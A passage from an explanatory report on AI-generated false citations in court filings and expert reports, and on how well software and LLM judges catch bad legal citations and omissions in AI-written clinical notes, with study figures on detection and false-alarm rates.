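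The outcome was much harsher in *LeDoux v. Outliers*, the supplements case. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the plaintiff was a nurse who said the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. Two of her experts cited the same articles with the same mistakes, which made the judge suspect that her lawyer had helped write their reports. The lawyer later conceded that she had helped and that two AI tools had produced the false references. The experts apparently had not verified them. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge excluded an expert under Rule 702, found the remaining evidence insufficient and dismissed the claims for good.

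In *Khoury v. Intermountain Healthcare*, a Utah case about Medicare and Medicaid billing, the plaintiff's side did not learn that its expert had used ChatGPT until the other side questioned him under oath, according to Dyer and colleagues. His report was apparently full of misquotations and false citations. Giampetruzzi, Montes and Mavromatis (2025) report in *Dismissal of False Claims Act Lawsuit Tainted by Expert’s AI Hallucinations* that the court dismissed the case in September 2025 at the federal government's request. The timing doesn't prove that the expert's report led to the dismissal.

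Some judges now ask lawyers for more than accurate filings, but their demands vary. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. A New York court went further in *Matter of Weber* in 2024, holding that lawyers must disclose AI use in evidence they want to submit. The expert in that case had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot and could not recall what he had asked it. In *LeDoux*, the judge fined the lawyer $3,000 and required her to certify in every later filing in the case that she had independently verified all citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026). Other judges' standing orders range from reminders to bans on AI, so lawyers have to check each court's rules.

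According to heise online's *Court cancels fee*, the Darmstadt regional court in Germany refused in November 2025 to pay a surgeon's €2,374.50 bill for an expert report because it concluded that AI had written much of the report and he had not disclosed this. The report referred to an accident that had not happened, and the surgeon had apparently never examined the plaintiff, but the case was not about false references. Guidance from IHK, the German chambers of commerce, listed the decision as not yet final.

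### Checking an expert's references

The check should begin with a record of where AI was used. The expert marks each passage and reference that AI found, summarised, drafted or formatted, and keeps the prompts and answers. The lawyers do the same for their own changes. In *Concord*, a lawyer used Claude, so asking only Chen whether she had used AI might not have revealed the problem.

Next, a checker opens every reference, including those the expert says AI did not touch, and saves a copy. The checker compares the declaration with the article's first page, looking at the title, all the authors, the journal, year, volume and pages. Ticking off each item separately helps, because the *Concord* error got through on a general impression that the article looked right. If the link fails, the checker searches for the title and then the authors. An article that nobody can find should come out of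 the declaration, along with any claim that depends on it.

The expert then highlights the passage that supports each statement, and the checker compares it with the statement. In Hancock's case, the checker would have compared his claim about video and text with the editorial's sentence about text, audio and video.

As with a brief, the checker has to compare the references again after the last edit, even if that edit only changed the formatting. The expert should read and sign only this final version.

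### What a lawyer can and cannot verify

A lawyer with no scientific training can do much of this checking. They can compare names, titles and dates, confirm that quoted words or numbers appear in the article, and see whether the journal has marked it as retracted. They can also often spot a claim that is stronger than its source, such as "25% is widely accepted" when the source gives "10% to 50%".

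A lawyer usually can't judge whether the study's method was sound, whether its results apply to the facts of the case or whether other specialists accept them. The expert has to answer those questions, and in an important case, so does a second specialist who did not help write the declaration.

Missing studies are the hardest thing to check for, as missing decisions are in a brief. A toxicologist could cite five real studies that link a chemical to cancer and leave out a larger one that found no link. The lawyer can ask the expert to name the strongest contrary study and explain why it doesn't change the opinion. If the expert says no contrary studies exist, the lawyer needs another specialist to search the literature before relying on that answer. The lawyer can also search the opposing expert's references for studies the declaration omits.

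## Software that checks legal citations and quotations

In *Concord*, Anthropic's lawyers missed a footnote whose title did not match the article it linked to. A program can make that kind of comparison in seconds, and software for checking briefs makes it for every court decision cited. Few products perform all of these steps, and only some of the steps are exact:

| Step | Exact or a judgement? |
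|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the citations in the text | Exact: fixed patterns |
| 2. Rewrite each one in standard form | Exact: fixed rules |
| 3. Look it up in a database of decisions | Exact |
| 4. Compare the case name and date | Date exact, name partly a judgement |
| 5. Fetch the text of the decision | Exact |
| 6. Find the quotation in the text | Exact if every character matches, otherwise a judgement |
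| 7. Decide whether the decision supports the claim | A judgement, usually by a language model |

### From a citation to a decision

The first three steps are easiest to see in *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, which documents a free service from Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. The program recognises a citation by its format, which is a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports and a page number. It corrects variants, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644", and looks for the result among 18.1 million citations.

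A citation lookup can fail in several ways. "33 Umbrella 422" is formatted like a citation, but there is no series called Umbrella. "1 U.S. 200" uses a real series, but the database has no such citation. "1 H. 150" could refer to any of three series, two of which have a decision on that page, so the program returns both and lets the user choose.

The service does not look up statutes, journal articles or "id.", which lawyers write to mean the source just cited. It looks up at most 250 citations per request. It can also miss short citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* reproduces a search for "130 S. Ct. at 608-09" that found nothing because the decision starts on page 599.

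Case names are hard to compare because lawyers abbreviate them. A program that requires identical names would reject a real case if the brief has "Dep't" where the database has "Department", but one that allows differences may accept the wrong case. GPTZero, which makes a reference checker, uses book titles to show why counting the differences isn't enough. The first Harry Potter book has "Philosopher's" in its British title and "Sorcerer's" in its American one, but both titles refer to the same book. Changing "Dragon" to "Golden" in *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* also alters only one word, but the new title no longer refers to that book.

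### Matching a quotation

Suppose a decision contains this invented sentence:

> A court may reduce the rent, having regard to the length of the delay and the cost of the repairs, if the tenant has not caused the damage.

Exact matching searches the decision for the quotation character by character. It catches every altered word, but it also rejects a quotation over a stray space or a hyphen. Approximate matching tolerates small differences. One common method counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, then calculates

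similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text).

The sentence has 139 characters, including spaces. The scores for three ways of quoting it are:

| Change in the brief | Edits | Similarity | Is the quotation fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" becomes "must" | 3 | 98% | No, the court now has no choice |
| "not" disappears | 4 | 97% | No, the condition is reversed |
| "..." replaces the words from "having" to "repairs", with the commas around them | 70 | 50% | Yes, if the omitted factors don't matter to the argument |

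A checker that accepted anything above 80% would pass both false quotations and reject the fair one. Short quotations have the same problem. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, who wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Removing "not" reverses the meaning, but the quotation still scores nearly 90%.

One added word can matter just as much. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) describes a brief that quoted a federal time limit as running from the "first" occurrence of a violation. The word "first" isn't in the statute, but the lawyer relied on it to argue that two years of claims were filed too late.

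A better program splits a quotation at the ellipsis and looks for each part separately. Both parts of the fair quotation then match exactly, but so do both parts of "if the tenant has ... caused the damage", where the ellipsis hides the word "not". The program therefore has to show the lawyer what the ellipsis replaced. For other changes, a list of the altered words is much more useful than a percentage.

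LexisNexis describes a tool called Check Quotes that flags a quotation if it doesn't match the source or the cited page. The lawyer can restore the original, keep the changes with proper markings or edit the text by hand. A judge can see from brackets that the lawyer changed a word, but not whether the change is fair.

### Judging whether the decision supports the claim

For the last step, the program has to identify the claim the brief cites the decision to support, find the relevant passages and judge whether they support it. A tool from Filevine, a legal software company, shows the claim and citation next to what it found in the decision, with a label such as "verified" or "mischaracterized".

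In a brief Filevine used to demonstrate its tool to Legal Tech Monitor, a lawyer wrote that a federal appeals court had squarely held that "100% healed" policies violate disability law. The tool reported that the phrase appears in the decision only in the plaintiff's request to return to full duty. A quotation check alone would have passed the phrase because it does appear in the decision.

The software can go wrong at each stage by misreading the claim, choosing the wrong passage or misjudging what the passage means. Clearbrief, an add-in for Microsoft Word, instead scores how close the lawyer's sentence is in meaning to the source. According to LawNext (2025), it does this without generative AI, so it can't invent anything. A low score can indicate that the source doesn't support the sentence, but a high score is probably weaker evidence that it does, because a court that rejects an argument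 often discusses it in much the same words as a court that accepts it.

### What the main products check

Some products check only whether a cited authority exists. Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, says that its lookup does not show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which "still takes a careful read". The Shepard's Verify function from LexisNexis confirms that an authority "exists and is retrievable". LawNext (2026) infers from this wording that the function does not check support either.

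Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says that Westlaw's Quick Check flags quotations that mischaracterise a case, warns about the authorities cited and suggests others. A newer Westlaw product, Litigation Document Analyzer, looks for misstatements of law throughout a brief. BriefCatch's RealityCheck also checks the wording of quotations and whether the cited source supports the point, and labels each citation green, yellow or red, according to Above the Law (2026).

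Charlotin has built a reference checker called PelAIkan. He links to sample reports from entries in his list of court rulings, so prospective users can compare the tool's output with what the court found. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) says users can check three documents a month for free.

### How accurate the software is

No independent evaluator seems to have published detection and false-alarm rates for any of these products. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* surveys checkers on sale in 2026 and gives some prices but no accuracy figures. Colbert's *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (2026) describes Thomson Reuters' own checking tools, also without accuracy figures.

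Filevine tested its own tool and gave Legal Tech Monitor access to the unpublished paper. The company ran the tool on briefs from 68 federal matters in which judges had identified possible AI errors. The tool flagged 38.2% of the 2,073 citations and marked 8.4% as severe. Filevine reports that the tool caught the same defects the courts had. But the paper, as Legal Tech Monitor describes it, gives no figure for how many of the other flags were correct. Every document in the sample was also already under suspicion, so the test does not show whether the tool would flag sound briefs just as often.

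The best-known independent figures measure how accurately AI research tools answer legal questions, not how well software checks citations and quotations. *Hallucination-Free?* found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. In the first version of the study, the researchers tested a different Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and they added the Westlaw tool later. LawNext (2024) objected that the first version compared Ask Practical Law AI's results with an executive's statement about the Westlaw tool.

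Those figures describe earlier versions of the products, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the test on the current ones. They also come from tools answering open questions. Checking a citation is easier because the brief already names the decision to read.

The most useful independent test of checking is the one in *Who Checks the Citations?*. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI drafting was rare, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them false. They then gave AI models access to CourtListener and web search and asked them to find the errors. These are the detection rates for OpenAI's GPT-5, which found the most errors overall, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the smallest share of false alarms:

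| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name belongs to another case | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The brief misstates the decision | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The checks got harder in the order they are done, from whether a cited decision exists to whether it supports the claim. Wrong page numbers were even harder to catch. GPT-5 found only about half of them, largely because free copies of decisions often lack the printed page numbers. The altered quotations used synonyms that kept the meaning, so the 95.2% result does not measure how often GPT-5 would notice a missing "not".

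Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection were wrong. An ordinary brief has a lower error rate, so a smaller share of each tool's flags would be correct.

For every 100 wrong citations, the collection had about 306 sound ones. While finding 84 of the 100, GPT-5 would have raised about 122 false alarms, or 0.4 for each sound citation. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations, two of them wrong, would give

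- GPT-5: 1.7 errors found and about 39 false alarms
- Claude: 1.3 errors found and about 6 false alarms.

This estimate is rough because the mix of citations in a real brief will differ, but it shows why a lawyer can't judge a checker by its detection rate alone. Someone has to look into all 39 false alarms, and a lawyer who has dismissed the first 30 may not look closely at the next flag.

Newer models may well do better, but whole briefs are harder than excerpts. Half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, and GPT-5 still reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

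In an unplanned result of the test, the models also found more than ten errors that lawyers had made themselves, including a citation to volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. One brief had misquoted "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all".

### Real decisions that the software can't find

American courts leave many decisions out of the printed law reports. Lawyers often cite these by a Westlaw number, such as "2006 WL 644442", which a free database may not recognise even if it has the decision. About 10% of the citations in the briefs collected for *Who Checks the Citations?* returned nothing on CourtListener.

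When CourtListener cannot find a citation, the tool's next step greatly affects the rate of false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude 10.9%. Claude often searched for the decision instead of its number. This avoids false alarms but leaves the number unchecked, so a real case with a wrong Westlaw number could pass.

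Ignoring Westlaw numbers would be worse. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* reports a quick review of recent entries on Charlotin's list, in which most filings with invented citations had at least one invented Westlaw number. Without a subscription, a reader can't easily tell invented numbers from real ones. Practice Source suggests that trial courts require lawyers to attach copies of unpublished cases, as a federal rule already does for appeals. Clearbrief says it has solved the problem by matching Westlaw numbers to its own database.

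The same uncertainty exists in England, where courts do not keep a full record of their own judgments, according to ICLR's *Reliable Sources of Legal Information for Litigants In Person*. A judgment that cannot be found may therefore still be real. The Inner Temple library in London offers to search databases and printed reports for people who need to confirm a citation. A checker should treat "not found" as a reason to search elsewhere and report it separately from "does not exist".

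### Invented decisions that look real

The opposite error can happen when a judge names an invented case while punishing the lawyer who cited it, because the name enters the databases as part of the judge's real decision. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis removed the searchable text of the fake decision in *Mata* and kept it only as an image inside the judge's ruling.

Both companies now put a warning above decisions that discuss such citations. Westlaw's notice refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and adds that they are not attributable to the court. Lexis's new notice mentions "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", next to a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had its older warning on 889 decisions, and Westlaw had its warning on 797.

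Neither company means to link the invented citations, but both have occasionally linked one to a real case with the same volume and page. Lexis has designed its new system to prevent this. A person who reads the warning will understand that the case is fake, but a program that searches the text for a case name may miss the warning, especially if it uses another database that has the ruling without it.

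GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* on CourtListener, so it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case and marked the citation as verified. The case was real, but an invented case could pass the same check if a judge had quoted it in a ruling. A checker should therefore treat a mention in another document as a lead and still find the decision itself or an entry in the court's own records.

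### Later decisions and missing ones

Citators such as Shepard's and KeyCite are older than AI checkers, and they have been tested independently. In a 2018 study that Legal Tech Monitor describes, law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 later mentions of cases, each labelled negative by at least one of three citators. All three labelled only 53 of them negative. He found that Shepard's had missed or mislabelled 33% of the mentions and KeyCite 38%. The products may have improved since, but a clean result from one of them does not prove that a case is still good law.

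Software helps least with finding contrary authority that a brief leaves out. Quick Check suggests relevant cases, and Thomson Reuters says it can list relevant cases that an opponent's brief omits. Filevine's citator searches for decisions with similar reasoning, even if they don't cite each other, and looks for conflicts. No independent test seems to show how often either tool finds an important missing decision.

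In the hypothetical rent dispute, a good checker should find the invented case and the two false quotations, and might flag the two decisions that don't support the argument. It could also list *Whitcombe*, the missing decision, perhaps among twenty other cases about rent. But a tool given only the brief doesn't have the bakery's lease, so the lawyer would have to recognise which case mattered.

### Use by opponents and courts

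Lawyers have good reason to run these tools on the other side's filings. Black reports that in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeal judge criticised both the lawyer who had cited fictitious cases and the opposing lawyer. She said that anyone who had read the brief and looked up the cases should have alerted the court.

The evidence that these tools work is mostly anecdotal. In *Using CoCounsel to Confirm AI Hallucination*, a post on Thomson Reuters' customer forum, a lawyer describes checking a suspicious filing with the company's AI assistant, confirming by hand that a cited case did not exist, and getting the motion dismissed. BriefCatch ran its checker on the brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, but only after the Fifth Circuit had listed the errors.

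In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose that courts screen filings as they arrive. They base the proposal on the test in their paper *Who Checks the Citations?*. There is little public evidence that any court does this routinely, and no published count of what such screening has caught. If the software raised false alarms as often as GPT-5, a court that rejected every flagged filing would turn away many sound ones, so a clerk would have to review the flags first.

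Some courts have instead made filers responsible for checking their filings. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made human review mandatory in November for all filings that use AI. A lawyer there can use a checker to decide where to look first, but a clean report would not satisfy the rule.

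## Software that checks clinical notes for unsupported and missing facts

Software that checks legal drafts struggles to find missing court decisions, partly because the source is the whole of the law. A program that checks a clinical note can read the note's entire source, whether a transcript or a patient's record, so in principle it can look for missing facts as well as unsupported ones. In tests so far, these programs have been fairly good at finding unsupported facts but poor at finding missing ones. Most use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the source and the draft and reports problems.

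### Checking each statement against the record

VeriFact, a program from Stanford, checks whether a patient's record supports the statements in a draft. It splits the draft into single statements, searches the record for passages about each one, and uses a language model to label the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" based on those passages. A statement that the record supports only in part counts as "not supported".

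Splitting sentences into separate claims helps because a sentence can be partly right. "Started apixaban for atrial fibrillation" claims both that the patient has atrial fibrillation and that someone started apixaban. If the record confirms the first but shows that the team only discussed the drug, the program can flag the second. But if the splitting loses a claim, the judge can't check it. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that models vary widely in how well they split notes into claims. Gemini extracted relevant and accurate facts from clinical notes, while Llama-3 extracted fewer and was less consistent.

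In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used the records of 100 hospital patients to test VeriFact. For each patient, they took a clinician's summary of the hospital stay and had an AI write another. They split these texts into 13,070 statements, some whole sentences and some single claims. Three clinicians checked each statement against the patient's record, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

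An early account of the study, *VeriFact* (2025), reports that on the AI-written texts the best set-up agreed with the correct answers on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. This doesn't quite show that the software is as good as a clinician, because the study compared the software with a majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes, but each clinician with another individual. The software's figures also come from the best of many set-ups, so a hospital that had to pick one in advance might get slightly worse results.

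Agreement with clinicians is a weak guide to how many errors a program finds, because most statements in an AI summary are true. If 90% are true, a program that approves every statement will agree with the clinicians 90% of the time without finding any errors.

Bedi and colleagues give a more direct figure for their software, which puts red flags on sentences it judges unsupported. In 46 documents that two clinicians had labelled, it flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences the clinicians had found. But in the hospital discharge summaries, it flagged about 23% of sentences when only 8.5% were unsupported, which implies that roughly one flag in three was correct.

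Some flags will be wrong because the record is incomplete. The clinicians in Chung et al.'s study had talked to patients and colleagues, so their texts contained more statements without support in the notes. For the same reason, the software is likely to flag details that a doctor adds to an AI draft from memory.

Some products, such as Abridge's, find passages in the transcript and link them to text in the note, so the clinician can judge whether the note is supported. This avoids the risk of a wrong automatic verdict, but the clinician has to open the links.

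### Notes with one known error

To test whether software can find omissions, researchers need notes from which a fact is known to be missing. For their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. They listed the facts in each transcript, repaired a note until it contained them all, and then made a copy with one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. The main test used 495 pairs.

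They began with an easier task than a real checker faces. The judge scored both versions of a note, and the researchers counted how often it gave the flawed version the lower score, with a tie worth half. They call the result paired discrimination. One judge gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%, so its result was

0.27 + (0.63 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.585.

Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1.

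Eight simple judges, all running on the same GPT model, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the four with instructions to look for missing facts, as well as to check that the transcript supported the note, scored just 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions. The other four had instructions only to check for support, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising.

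In practice, a checker has only one version of the note. Given a single version, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the notes without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result depends partly on the model. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the same prompts to a Gemini model, it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and no more than 3.6% of the sound ones. The model was still much better at spotting added or altered content. Newer models may narrow that gap, but a buyer can't assume they have closed it.

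Two studies outside medicine found the same weakness. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues that Fox and colleagues summarise, models received both an original document and an edited copy. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, they scored 86% to 99.5% at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 57% on omissions. They recovered much of that loss when the researchers put a marker wherever text was missing. A note checker can't add such markers, because it would have to know already where the gaps were.

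*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models review answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a set that contain a double letter, after planting errors in some of them. The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Subtracting the models' false alarms on correct keys reduced this lead, leaving 30 percentage points for added answers and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 was not clearly different from zero.

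### Changes that did not help

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of change to improve the question they asked the judge. The table shows how each affected the detection rate on notes with omissions and the false-alarm rate. Ranges cover results from several judges.

| Change | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about missing facts as well as unsupported ones | From 1–10% to 5–42% | From 2–9% to 6–32% |
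| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | From 10–42% to 1–8% | From 7–32% to 2–7% |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | From 1–40% to 2–42% | From 2–32% to 2–32% |
| Tell the judge outright to report omissions | From 13% to 26% | 12% before and after |
| Let a program rewrite the prompt | From 13% to 8% | 6% before and after |

The first two changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged notes in general. When asked about missing facts, the judge also began to flag up to a third of the sound notes, so a buyer shown only the detection rates might wrongly think that asking had solved the problem.

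Fox and colleagues tested a direct instruction to report omissions on a judge that their own company uses. The judge's prompt had said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not help. The direct instruction was the only change that raised detection without more false alarms, but the judge still flagged one in eight sound notes.

Tuning a checker on a small sample can make it worse on new cases. In one attempt at automatic rewriting, the new prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones.

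Giving one judge model more time to reason raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But the judge also got better at finding added content, so the gap between the two tasks remained.

### Listing the facts first

Listing the source's facts before looking at the draft helped most, and a careful doctor can do this by hand. Fox and colleagues replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones, such as whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy. They tested two versions.

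In the first, one call to a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second call removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38. The software then checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 2.7% of the sound notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

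The second version is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts, check each one and give the note a score out of ten. The software runs the prompt three times and flags the note if at least two scores are below ten. It caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and 58.9% of notes with a critical omission, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

An automatic prompt-writing program produced this prompt in an earlier search, where the prompt performed poorly. The model had no reasoning stage and a short limit on its answers, so it had no room to carry out the instructions. The prompt began to work when Fox and colleagues lifted those restrictions.

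The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the first version 45 cents. The first version's flags are more useful because they include the missing fact and a quote from the transcript. The single prompt gives only a score, so the doctor has to search the transcript to find out what is wrong.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79.

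How the software combines those answers also affects how many omissions it catches. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes an average. In a smaller test, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% from the same answers, with no more false alarms. A vendor that reports only a "completeness score" may therefore be leaving out its most useful results.

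Like any completeness check, the first version is poor at catching fabrications. It scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than all eight simple judges, so it needs a support check alongside it.

The test may also have favoured the method. Fox and colleagues built their notes by listing facts from transcripts, and the first version works in much the same way, partly with the same models. They answer that a simpler listing method with its own prompts did about as well. They also had a doctor judge ten notes on which the first version and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without telling the doctor which verdict came from which. The doctor agreed with the first version on all ten.

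However, that doctor was the lead author, and the authors' company, Composo, sells tools of this kind. They have published the test notes, prompts and judges' answers, so others can repeat the work. Independent researchers have found a similar failure but have not confirmed the remedy. According to Fox and colleagues, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges did little better than chance at assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete.

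### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 15.4% of them have an important omission, the rate in the audit of three commercial scribes. Then 154 notes have such an omission and 846 don't. The table applies each checker's rates to these two groups.

| Checker | Notes flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rates from the constructed notes* | | | | |
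| Best simple judge | 68 | 13 | 55 | 141 |
| Fact-by-fact check | 61 | 38 | 23 | 116 |
| Single listing prompt | 109 | 57 | 52 | 97 |
| *Rates from real scribe notes* | | | | |
| Best simple judge | 129 | 46 | 83 | 108 |
| Fact-by-fact check | 270 | 80 | 190 | 74 |
| Single listing prompt | 505 | 131 | 374 | 23 |
| Single listing prompt, new cut-off | 94 | 50 | 44 | 104 |

On the constructed notes, about 62% of the fact-by-fact check's flags are correct, so they are well worth a doctor's time. But 116 of the 939 notes with no flag have an omission. A doctor who sees no flag should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an omission only from about 15% to 12%, which is too little to justify skipping the check by hand.

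The lower half of the table shows results for 261 notes written by the commercial scribes. Both listing methods caught many more omissions there but also raised far more false alarms. The single prompt flagged half of all the notes. Real notes leave out more than the repaired ones did, and the fact-by-fact check marked about twice as many facts as missing from each one.

Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions, because the comparison notes were those in which the audit had confirmed no errors, and its reviewers were strict about confirming them. The correct flags are also uncertain, because a real note with an omission may contain other errors, and a simple judge that flagged one of those would be credited with finding the omission. The fact-by-fact check is easier to assess because it identifies what is missing. According to an automated comparison of the wording, 34 of its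 45 correct flags identified the fact that the audit had found missing.

Fox and colleagues then set a stricter cut-off for the single prompt, apparently using the same 261 notes, which would make the results in the last row somewhat optimistic. A clinic would need to set its own cut-off using a sample of its notes that someone had checked by hand, because it can't rely on a cut-off or detection rate from a vendor's test set.

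### A fact that survives elsewhere in the note

Fox and colleagues created 57 pairs in which they removed a fact from its main place in the note but left a full mention elsewhere. For example, a penicillin allergy might be missing from the allergy section but still appear in the history. The fact-by-fact check flagged none of the 57. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

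These cases lower the overall results. Without them, the fact-by-fact check would have caught about 31% of the omissions and the single prompt 44%.

The fact is still in the note, so the software is arguably right. In most of the pairs where the second mention survived, a doctor who read the assessment and plan would find it. But in 55 of 61 pairs across the whole collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the removed one, where the next reader may not look.

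Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. The software would then look for the allergy under "Allergies", not just anywhere in the note. They have not tested this, and it might produce many new false alarms in notes with unusual headings.

### How software decides which facts matter

A completeness check needs a way to choose which facts to look for. Some software avoids this problem by checking for a fact it is given. For example, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and change little if it doesn't.

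They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, not clinical notes. In each pair, one summary was complete and the other had an omission. The method picked out the one with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to between 59% and 62% after they allowed for changes in wording that kept the meaning, so much of the original result came from differences in wording rather than missing facts. Two of the three authors work at Intapp, a software company.

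Other checkers have to grade importance themselves. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact check does this with written criteria based on harm to the patient, but people may not agree with its grades. In their study, a doctor reviewed ten facts that the software had graded critical. The doctor agreed with only one of those grades on a first reading and six after considering the context, but thought all ten facts mattered clinically.

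Bedi and colleagues' software, CARE, learns from human-written summaries which source sentences a good summary should keep. GPT-5 first labels these sentences in each document after reading a human-written summary of it. A cheaper model then scores new documents without such a summary.

CARE's advantage is that a hospital can choose how many misses to tolerate. The software sets its thresholds using documents with labelled errors, so that on average it leaves no more than, say, 15% of a document's omissions unflagged. This limit holds only if the labels are right and new documents resemble the labelled ones.

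CARE met the 15% target on all five collections, but on the longest records it did so by flagging most of the text. In hospital discharge records averaging 358 sentences, it put blue flags on 236, so a doctor would still have to reread two-thirds of the record and would save little work. The software also left at least one omission unflagged in most of the long documents.

To build OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues had a language model go through 5,000 hospital admissions and mark which sentences in each patient's notes the doctor had included in the summary. They used these labels to train a smaller model to predict which sentences a doctor would include. To check a new AI summary, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences in the patient's notes that a doctor would most likely include and asks a language model which of them are missing.

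In 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions from OmitEHR and the top ten from a rival method, in which a language model judged importance directly. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten suggestions per summary and 3.3 of the rival's. Both clinicians confirmed 2.8 of OmitEHR's and 0.7 of the rival's. OmitEHR also cost much less, at 3 to 13 cents a summary, and took under 20 seconds.

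These figures measure how many suggestions were useful, not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To count the missed omissions, clinicians would have needed to read about 580 sentences per admission. The clinicians also saw an AI-written explanation beside each suggestion, and the study included no deliberately wrong suggestions to test whether they were agreeing too easily.

Software that learns from past notes also copies their gaps. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention in their summaries that a patient can't afford a medicine, OmitEHR will probably not flag an AI summary that leaves this out. CARE has a milder form of this problem, because its labels start from a single human-written summary. A hospital could reduce the risk by always checking certain facts, such as allergies and changes to medicines, whatever score the software gives them.

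### What clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether CARE's flags help people. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI summaries, 37 with the flags and 38 without. In each review, they highlighted important facts that the summary had left out and then edited the summary.

Without the flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With the flags, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, counting every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% with the flags, and the increase from 50.4% could have been due to chance. The average review took about 11 minutes either way.

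The software alone flagged 56.7% of the omissions in this study, compared with roughly 89% in automated tests on the same two collections. The clinicians found another 22.3% that it had missed, so they were still looking for omissions themselves.

It is less clear whether the flags improved the finished summaries. No clinician scored them, and in an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags. The clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at about the same rate whether or not the software had flagged them. Bedi and colleagues did not record which flags the clinicians accepted or rejected, so the study can't show whether they overlooked the flags or disagreed with them.

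## How long a real check takes

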